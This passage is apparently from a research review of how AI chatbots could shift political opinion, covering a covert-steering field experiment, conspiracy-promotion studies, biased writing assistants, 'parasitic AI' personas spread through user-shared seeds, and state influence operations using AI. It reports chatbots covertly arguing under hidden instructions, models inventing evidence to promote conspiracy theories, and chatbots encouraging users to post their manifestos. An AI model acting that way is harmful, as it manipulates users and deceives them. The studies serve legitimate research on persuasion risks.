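A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, but it needs users to raise a useful subject. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 conversations that Americans had with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations.

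These shares rise as a vote approaches. In 2024, election-related activity was below 0.5 percent of all Claude use but rose to just over 1 percent shortly before the presidential election, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. That figure includes business use, so it is not directly comparable with the 2026 figure. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people sought more political information near elections, and that Claude gave them information instead of recommendations.

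A small share of conversations can still involve many people. A reader commented on Free Systems that one user may start many conversations on the same topic, so the share of conversations is a poor guide to the share of users. It can also understate the share of users, because someone who asks about an election once in two hundred conversations is still a user the chatbot could influence on that subject. Participants in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues averaged about 65 conversations in eight weeks. If 0.51 percent of conversations concerned elections and these were spread randomly across users, about 28 percent of such users would have at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because people interested in politics raise it repeatedly.

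### An eight-week field experiment

The best evidence on what a company could achieve by steering its own chatbot comes from the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. That is fewer than one in a thousand, though the researchers asked people to complete months of surveys as well as use a new chatbot.

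Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. Like its commercial rivals, it had web search, voice and file uploads, and people could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. Their trust in it rose slightly during those weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In the stealth group, 1,422 people used the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on a basic income. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used it without those instructions, but the smaller group also had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

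The chatbot's hidden instructions were to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add a sentence or two for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation.

The researchers chose basic income partly to give the chatbot a good chance of succeeding. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it is easy to bring up in a chat about work. Everyday money and work topics made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the platform and economic problems another 1.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

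The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned a basic income to 60 percent of the stealth group at least once. It mentioned one in about 3.4 percent of conversations, or roughly two conversations per person in eight weeks.

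The resulting effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.069. Interim weekly surveys detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

### Why rarity does not fully explain the result

The simplest explanation is that most people hardly ever heard the argument. Velez and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect on those who did hear it. They used the random assignment rather than comparing these people with everyone else, because someone who often talks about money may already think differently about a basic income. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60 because the chatbot sometimes mentioned the policy without clearly taking that side. If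 the hidden instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the whole average effect came from about half of the group, and the effect on that half was about twice the average.

That gives 0.068 standard deviations, with a margin from zero to 0.136. If rarity alone were the explanation, the figure should have been close to the 0.36 from the open conversation.

Hearing the argument more often did not seem to persuade people more either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. Both averages are small, so the comparison is weak evidence of what twenty such conversations would do.

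In a separate survey, the platform's two AI models moved opinion about a basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation, so a poor choice of model does not explain the result. A chatbot can also persuade people while following covert instructions. Before the main experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to defend social media's effect on mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. It moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. The effect was about 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable by about nine weeks.

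The main difference between the social media test and the basic income experiment was probably that people in the first were discussing social media itself. In the basic income experiment, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversations. Someone who wants help with a household budget has little reason to think about two sentences on welfare policy. The chatbot also had more trouble arguing against a basic income in passing, and often granted the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. The stealth effect was smaller among supporters of the policy (0.022) than among opponents (0.057), although supporters moved more in the open conversations.

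Fading probably explains part of the gap too. Among people who gave the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about double the figure for the whole group and two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This group selected itself, so the comparison is only suggestive. The tenfold gap may be roughly a factor of 2 because some people never heard the argument, times 2 because the effect faded, times 2.5 because a passing remark persuades less than an open conversation.

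### What the users noticed

Although the steering was mild, it slightly worsened people's opinion of the chatbot. On a five-point scale, people in the stealth group agreed more strongly that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by about 0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from trying the same thing.

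The downside looks small, since neither trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages people sent fell. Message counts are a poor test, though, because the researchers paid people to keep chatting. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

The experiment is also relevant to the replacement view, because participants had at least a month to develop some trust in the chatbot. The effect was larger among those who trusted it before the arguments began (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

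### Two ways to reach a million people

Suppose a campaign texts a million people who disagree with its position before a state referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month. If 1.7 percent reply, that is 17,000 people, and if 10 to 20 percent of those stay for a real conversation, 1,700 to 3,400 remain. If 21 percent of them change sides, as people did after the open conversation in the field experiment, the campaign wins over about 360 to 710 people.

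Suppose a company has a million users who disagree with it about the same policy, and it covertly steers its chatbot for eight weeks. The stealth effect on support was 1 percentage point, so about 10,000 of them would change sides. Given the margin of error, the result could be anywhere from a loss of 16,000 supporters to a gain of 37,000.

Both calculations use numbers from settings that may not be comparable. The reply rate comes from an election campaign, while the 21 points come from people who were paid and had used the researchers' chatbot for months. The texting figure assumes that voters who answer a campaign's chatbot are as persuadable as those participants, that people who reply and then drop out aren't persuaded at all, and that the effect doesn't fade before the vote. If the full effect applied to all 17,000 people who replied, the campaign would win over about 3,600. With the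 Wisconsin reply rate, it would win over only 190 to 380. The company's figure assumes that its users chat about as often as the paid participants and see similar prompts to talk about the economy.

If the central estimates are right, the steered chatbot wins over 14 to 28 times as many people as the texts do, because its larger audience more than makes up for the much weaker argument each user hears. The company's figure is uncertain enough that the texts could still do better, but even a tenth of a percentage point across a million users would be 1,000 people.

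Nearly all strangers ignore a machine, as the necessity view predicts. But the bypass view is also partly right, because the company in the example reaches most of its users without help from any friend or local leader. The company is limited by how rarely it can bring up the subject and how little it can say without being detected.

### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of it. If the advertisements had changed minds, he argues, voters should have swung late to the Republicans, and the polls should have partly missed it. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

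Comparing the polls with the result cannot isolate the effect of AI, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without it. They might have lost by more. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to advertising, such as which voters agree to answer them, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. And if an advertisement changes someone's mind in September, an October poll already includes the change, so only very late persuasion would show up in the comparison.

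AI-generated advertisements also have no obvious advantage over ordinary ones, which barely moved votes in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues. The AI-generated ones may even do worse. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by a foundation for political consultants in which adding an AI disclaimer to a video, real or fake, made voters trust it less.

Spending on advertisements also doesn't measure everything the parties did with AI. Republican strategists used it to simulate how voters would react to events and to scan social media for changes in opinion, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Some people on the Democratic side used chatbots. One chatbot texted more than a million voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, who went on to win the Wisconsin court election easily, but fewer than one in a hundred of them replied, so it probably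 contributed little to her win.

The midterm results are evidence against very large effects. If AI advertising could move ten percent of voters, Republicans would probably have done better. But the texting campaign in the example above would change at most about 0.07 percent of votes, which no poll could detect. An effect the size of the stealth experiment's would also be hard to detect. Tadepalli's evidence includes no test of a company steering its own chatbot.

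### How the effect could grow

People could come to use chatbots much more, which would give an AI more chances to raise its argument. But if every participant in the experiment had heard the argument, and it had affected the others as much as it affected those who did hear it, the average effect would only have doubled, from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations. To raise the effect further, heavier use would have to make each mention more persuasive or let repeated mentions add up. The effect was larger among the people who had used the platform most before the arguments began, but most of the differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on.

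A change in what people use chatbots for could matter more. Free Systems quotes a July *New York Times* report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in. When a user raises the subject, a chatbot can discuss it at length without seeming to push anything, and the conversation looks much more like the ones that persuaded people in surveys. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics tend to follow it closely and are hard to persuade. That may hold for presidential candidates, but even a politically engaged voter may have no view on county council elections and ballot questions that hardly anybody follows. A reader of Free Systems mentions using chatbots for those.

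People who ask an AI for advice are also easy to steer. 虎嗅网 describes an experiment in which an AI quietly promoted one of two books, and 68 percent of people chose that book. Choosing a book is much easier than abandoning a political view, but someone who has never heard of either candidate for county treasurer may give that vote about as little thought as a choice of book.

Companies could also train models specifically to persuade. Velez and colleagues changed only their chatbot's instructions, and Linch argues that experiments often fail to bring out a model's full ability. In one of his examples, contractors rated arguments by the model GPT-4o as better than about 78 percent of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly had the same model post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it did better than 98 percent of users. The two scores measure different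 things, though, and everyone on that forum had come to argue. A more persuasive model would still have too few people to talk to, so if training doubled the effect of a conversation, the texting campaign would win over at most 1,430 people in a million.

Training would help more if it taught a model to find openings that others miss, to persuade in two sentences, or to write a first text that people want to answer. None of these experiments measured these skills. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, expects limited gains from better arguments. 虎嗅网 reports that he thinks people's capacity to be persuaded is closer to its upper limit than its lower one.

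Bolder steering would avoid some of these limits. A company could have its chatbot argue more often and at greater length, or slant all its answers politically, but users would be more likely to notice. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a neutral chat, compared with only 0.12 for the stealth chatbot. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in the answers. But detection protects people only if they are willing to leave. Users who rely on a chatbot for work may put up with a lot of politics, and the study did not test how much. A company that cares about the outcome of a single vote might also accept losing some customers afterwards.

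A small effect can decide a close election. If a million people vote and a third of them use the steered chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point among those users switches about 3,300 votes from one side to the other. This changes the margin by about 6,700 votes, or two-thirds of a percentage point of all votes cast. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter, but expect smaller ones when the issue is more polarised or the election more prominent. The most likely targets are therefore close votes on subjects most people have not thought about, such as the ballot measures on which campaign letters already move a few percent of voters.

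## Whether people pass on what an AI told them

If a chatbot persuades someone to support a basic income, that person may repeat the argument to a friend who never used the chatbot. This matters most to a campaign that gets few conversations. An AI may persuade few people directly, because strangers mostly ignore a campaign's texts, and Velez and colleagues found that openings for persuasion rarely come up in ordinary chatbot use. The total could still be large if those people pass the argument on.

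### How much sharing adds

Suppose an AI persuades n people, and everyone who changes their mind persuades r others on average. The total, T, is the first n people plus everyone whom somebody in the total persuaded, so T = n + rT. Solving for T gives:

> total persuaded = n ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

If the AI persuades 1,000 people and r is 0.2, they persuade another 200, who persuade 40, who persuade 8, and so on, for a total of 1,250. If r is 0.5, the rounds shrink more slowly and the total is 2,000. The total climbs steeply as r approaches 1, reaching 10,000 at 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.95.

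The formula breaks down when r is 1, because every round is then as large as the one before. Above 1, the rounds keep growing, and with r at 1.2 the tenth round alone would add more than 6,000 people. Growth then stops only when people run out of friends who haven't heard the argument or who might still accept it. Even with r above 1, a chain that starts with a handful of people can die out early by chance.

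The formula comes from marketing, where Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) uses it to estimate how many people will see an advertisement that viewers can forward. In a longer version, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) advise big companies to buy a large audience with ordinary advertising and treat sharing as a bonus, rather than count on a few people to start an epidemic of sharing. They call this approach "Big Seed Marketing".

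Persuasion has a lower r than forwarding, since many people who hear an argument reject it. Someone who tells five friends and persuades one in ten of them has an r of 0.5. That would double the number of people persuaded by the texting campaign in the earlier example, from 360–710 to 720–1,420. The campaign would need an r of about 0.93 to 0.96 to match the 10,000 people persuaded by the company with the steered chatbot, even if none of the company's users told anyone. Sharing makes up for a small audience only when r is close to 1 or above it.

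Experiments on turnout give some idea of what r can be. Nickerson found that about 60 percent of the effect of a canvasser's visit passed to the other voter in the home, which is an r of about 0.6 for that one step. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, the message brought out more than four voters through close friends for every voter it brought out directly. But many of the people who influenced a friend would have voted anyway, so the formula does not describe them well. Similarly, a person who already supports a basic income could get a good new argument from a chatbot and repeat it for years without counting as someone the AI persuaded.

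Opinions probably spread less well than reminders to vote. The AI in the study of champion debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and few people could repeat more than two or three of them to someone else. So r may fall after the first round, as each retelling leaves out more of the argument. r may also depend on how many people have already changed their minds, if opinion change is a complex contagion, in which a person needs contact with several others who hold the new view.

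### What people would post after talking to an AI

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how talking to an opinionated chatbot affects people's later conversations with one another. The closest evidence on r concerns social media posts and comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), the July revision of a January paper with a different title.

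In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o shifted belief by similar amounts in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, promoting the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking it still lowered belief by 11.

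The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when debunking one. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

Before and after these conversations, participants wrote a post about their theory as if for a public social media platform and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted people as willing to spread the theory if their post supported it and they rated their chance of sharing the post above 50 out of 100. After debunking, the share willing to spread their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

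Promoting the theory had much less effect than debunking it. The share of people willing to spread the theory rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude and by 8.5 after one with Grok, though both estimates fell just short of statistical significance. Gemini produced no clear change, and GPT-5.2 lowered the share by 20.8 points. Costello and colleagues report that debunking affected posts 28 times as much as promotion did in the full sample, largely because the drop with GPT-5.2 offset the results from the other three models. Among conversations in which the AI did what the researchers asked, the ratio was about three to one.

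That is still a large gap, given that the same conversations moved belief about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful with claims that might turn out to be false, because spreading falsehoods damages their reputation. Strength of belief may also explain a little of the gap. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7 percent that far, and someone who merely thinks a theory has some merit has less reason to post about it. But the gap in debunking's favor also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved the AI's way at all, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

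Reputation can't be the whole explanation either. The share of the debunking group willing to spread the theory fell by 24 points, so at least 24 percent must have been willing at the start, when they were only half convinced. These people were evidently not too embarrassed to post it. Perhaps most of the participants who would ever post the theory were already willing to, and becoming more convinced didn't make the rest willing.

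### What this implies for false messages

If the pattern holds outside the experiment, r is lower for a false conspiracy theory than for its correction. An AI promoting such a theory would then have to persuade most of its believers itself. This fits Mercier's view that people guard their reputations, and it counts against the idea that a few thousand chatbot conversations could start a belief spreading widely from person to person.

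Passing a claim on also exposes it to correction. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A sceptical friend could make some of the same corrections, but would not have a transcript of everything the chatbot had said.

The reassurance may apply mainly to claims that people recognise as disreputable. Everyone in the experiment had read an explanation of what a conspiracy theory is and had chosen one, so they knew that others might laugh at them. An invented figure for the cost of a basic income comes with no such warning. People have no reason to be careful about repeating a claim if they don't suspect it is false, and few people in the debaters study had such suspicions.

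A manipulator could also avoid false claims. Even when GPT-4o had to be accurate, it raised belief in the theories somewhat by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI promoting the theories raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Someone who repeats a misleading set of true facts runs little risk of looking foolish, because each fact would pass a fact-check.

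Mock posts are a limited measure of sharing. Nobody published anything, for ethical reasons, so the experiment recorded only the intentions people stated a few minutes after the conversation. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such intentions predict real sharing fairly well. They also argue that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, since that should have raised sharing as much as belief. But r depends on what readers make of a post, and these posts had no readers. Eight extra posts per hundred conversations could have a large effect or almost none, depending on who sees them and whether somebody pays to promote them.

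The "human conduits" argument is about what people tell their friends in private, so a public post is also the wrong test for it. Asking a friend "have you heard about this?" takes much less confidence than posting the same claim publicly under one's own name. The risk to the speaker's reputation is lower and the listener is more likely to trust the speaker, so r for a false claim could be higher in conversation than in the mock posts. Friends can also challenge the claim, which would lower r.

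### Text that people send as their own

People can also pass on text an AI wrote without the AI having argued with them first. Someone who accepts an AI's suggested sentence in an email sends it to readers who know the sender and may never learn that an AI wrote it.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a biased writing assistant could change people's views on a public issue, following earlier findings that one may affect film and restaurant reviews. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on the early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to favour one side. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely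 as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the negative one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Laziness explains some of this, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more closely. But participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences tended to favor the assistant's view. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without an assistant. Each assistant shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most participants found the suggestions balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

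Later experiments extended the result to more contested subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions from the assistant influenced opinions more than the same suggestions presented as plain text. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. Warning people about the bias before or after they used the assistant made no difference.

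That last result is surprising, because warnings cut the effect of an openly arguing chatbot by a quarter to a half. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a possible reason. They interviewed 19 people while replaying a recording of each one's writing session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI's suggestions tended to appear before writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged and developed the AI's ideas instead of finding their own, and topics it had raised appeared even in sentences they wrote themselves. They felt fully in control because they could change anything. Warnings may fail to help writers resist the AI's influence because the writers don't feel that anyone is persuading them.

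All these assistants had instructions to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary ones in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time. In more than half of those cases, they preferred it because it seemed to express their opinion better.

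Readers who did not know about the AI rated these writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and much more informative (by 23.4) than when the same people used their own words. Most writers said they did not want to look more extreme, but in a follow-up, warning writers that the AI tends to have this effect changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. The researchers halved the exaggeration by having the AI write several versions and picking the one closest to the writer's own position, but writers liked the result less.

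The AI's help also made the writers more convincing. In one experiment, readers could give some of a 20-pence stake to a paragraph's author, hoping the author would return a share of the profit. They gave about 1.6 pence more when an AI had helped with the paragraph. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion by 1.4 points more than unassisted ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no advantage where the AI had changed this little.

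This is an unusual two-step flow, in which the AI improves a message just before a person passes it on. It would raise r a little. It would not push the public in any one direction, because the assistants made writers on both sides of an issue sound surer of what they already thought. A company that wanted to push the public one way would have to add a slant, as Jakesch and colleagues did, and its users would then pass the slanted text on to their own readers. The assistant could do this only when someone was writing about the subject, but a person writing a political post is already about to share it.

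The readers in these experiments were strangers to the writers. Friends might trust the text more because of whose name is on it, or notice that it doesn't sound like the person they know.

### Words without opinions

Millions of people have picked up words from chatbots without anyone trying to persuade them to. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, especially "delve", far more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in unscripted speech, where a speaker cannot paste in a chatbot's text. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in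 November 2022.

"Delve" appeared about 44 percent more often than this estimate in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also rose and has stayed up. The rise was strongest for the words most characteristic of ChatGPT, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates.

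An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatting with an AI can cause people to pick up its words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

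The podcasts can't show how far the words spread from person to person. A host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from a colleague's AI-written email or from another podcast. In a simple simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a source connected to many people at once also changed the language of people who never dealt with it directly. The simulation illustrates how this could happen but doesn't measure how much it does.

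Words also spread much more easily than opinions, because nobody has to give up a belief to say "delve" and no friend will argue against it. Yakura and colleagues call this influence on vocabulary incidental and distinguish it from persuasion by AI. A shared vocabulary could carry opinions if its words implied a position, as "death tax" does for a tax on inheritance, but "meticulous" doesn't imply one.

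The later decline of "delve" is more relevant to opinions. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. By then, the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it because they didn't want to sound inauthentic. If so, people readily passed on what they had picked up from an AI until it threatened their reputation. Participants in the conspiracy experiment similarly held back from posting what an AI had made them believe.

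### Users who post for a chatbot

Some people have kept posting an AI's material even though doing so considerably damaged their reputations. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who came to believe that their chatbot had woken up as a conscious being with its own name and character. Many then posted manifestos the chatbot had written about spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files for recreating a particular character elsewhere. By summer 2025, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text.

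According to Lopez, the chatbots encouraged much of this, and their users carried it out. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a character of the right kind. Seeds could therefore spread from user to user, and r would be above 1 if each user who posted a seed led more than one other person to do the same.

The evidence on how many people are affected is very weak. Lopez looked through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts but did not count the confirmed cases or sample users systematically. Even several thousand cases would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. People who kept their chatbot's manifesto to themselves, or laughed at it, would not appear in such a search. Lopez also lists traits that seem to make people vulnerable, including heavy drug use and mental illness, but has no comparison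 group to show how much more common these are among the people affected.

It is also unclear how much the phenomenon spread from person to person. Lopez dates the boom to the start of April 2025 and mainly blames an update to ChatGPT a few days earlier. A change to a widely used product can produce thousands of similar cases at once, without any user influencing another. But in the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often begun with a seed from somebody else. Telling these two explanations apart would require tracing where each user first came across the idea.

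The users' motives are also disputed. Lopez compares the chatbot characters to parasites that use people to reproduce. A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* replied that the users may be acting out of misguided kindness, believing they are helping fellow beings in trouble. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, notes that people have so far mostly used the parasite comparison to describe what happened, and asks what it would predict.

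These users had little success reaching outsiders. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly shut down their posts, and many of the users moved to new forums where most of the other members were similar users or chatbots, and where such users and chatbots sometimes wrote most of the other posts too.

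## Hiring, deceiving or imitating trusted people

The Reddit users who posted for their chatbots mostly talked to one another. A manipulator who wants a wider audience can go to people who already have one. Step 5 of the necessity argument is reassuring only if those people refuse to spread the message, notice that someone is using them, or cost too much. States and companies have tried to overcome these obstacles by hiring trusted people, deceiving them or imitating them, and several attempts have become public since 2024.

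### Paying for a voice

In September 2024, the US Department of Justice charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding Tenet Media, a video company in Tennessee. The department said in *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* that they had spent nearly $10 million on thousands of videos that drew millions of views.

According to the charges, Tenet received $9.7 million from RT, and $8.7 million of it went to the production companies of three commentators (*Tenet Media accused of funneling millions from Russia to right-wing influencers*, The Express Tribune). One of them allegedly got $400,000 a month for four weekly videos. Prosecutors also say that the RT employees and Tenet's founders deceived two commentators, one with more than 2.4 million YouTube subscribers (*U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing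 influencers millions*, CBS News). They accuse none of the influencers of wrongdoing and say that some had false information about where the money came from (*Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation*, ABC News). If that is right, these commentators had no chance to refuse to work for Russia, because they didn't know they were doing so.

The hired voices were expensive. The videos got more than 16 million views on YouTube, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda*. Not counting views on other platforms, that works out to about 60 cents per view, while an ordinary online video ad usually costs a few cents.

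RT could have had AI write thousands of scripts for almost nothing, so it was presumably paying to reach the hosts' subscribers, who had already decided to listen to them. The videos discussed American subjects such as immigration and inflation, on which the hosts had their own opinions, so RT may not have had to dictate much.

However, the Tenet case is weaker evidence of how valuable these voices were. Officials who spend a state's money lose none of their own if a project fails. Tenet also made its deals in 2023, when AI could write a monologue but could not yet produce a convincing presenter to deliver it. Nobody measured whether the videos changed any viewer's mind. The creators in the 2024 field experiment shifted their followers' views a little, but many of Tenet's viewers probably agreed with the hosts already.

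Buyers have kept paying for human voices as AI text has become cheaper and better. In 2025 Bridges Partners, a firm working for Israel's foreign ministry, disclosed an influencer campaign in a filing with the US government. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, estimated from the filing that each post cost about $6,100 to $7,400. Companies seek out trusted organisations too. OpenAI was behind a child-safety coalition that asked nonprofits for support. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit FairPlay for Kids, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement, as Futurism reported in *Open Secrets*. Trusted people do sometimes refuse, but Golin could consider OpenAI's role only because he found out about it.

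In two operations that AI companies exposed in 2026, the operators used AI to manage the people they had hired. One was in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator ran a daily news service through Radio Lengo Songo. Investigators had earlier reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created the station in 2017. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator used Claude both to work pro-Russian talking points into stories and to manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude flagged the political element in the staff scores, the operator kept that element under a neutral name.

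The other operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Its leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. The staff were real people, and OpenAI believes they did not know they were working for a Russian group. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that they wrote most of the center's original material. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, some of which discussed wages, hiring and firing.

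Local people were useful to both operations even though a model could have written everything. A local researcher can phone an expert and ask for an interview, as Dark Clark's staff did, and a local station already has listeners. AI made it easier for a few foreigners to run such an organisation, which lowers the cost of hiring trusted people but doesn't make them unnecessary.

### Deceiving people who pass things on

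Someone who repeats a false story in good faith does not have to be paid and cannot reveal who is behind it. Dark Clark, the widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has found, worked this way. Its operators told their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

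The hoax reached a new audience at each step because the school, the journalists and the politician each had people who listened to them. It also fitted a grievance many Poles already had. AI contributed little. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that making fake material with AI made up a minority of the Russian group's work. The group did spread faked audio, including a clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

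AI mattered more to "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes alongside Dark Clark. Its operators invented seven journalists and used AI to pitch and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 of these articles. One of the outlets, Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 by four of the invented journalists. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the language sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years ago.

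Some of these successes were modest. One invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and publish without prior review by staff. The operation did deceive some editors, but the articles they published often drew few comments or reactions.

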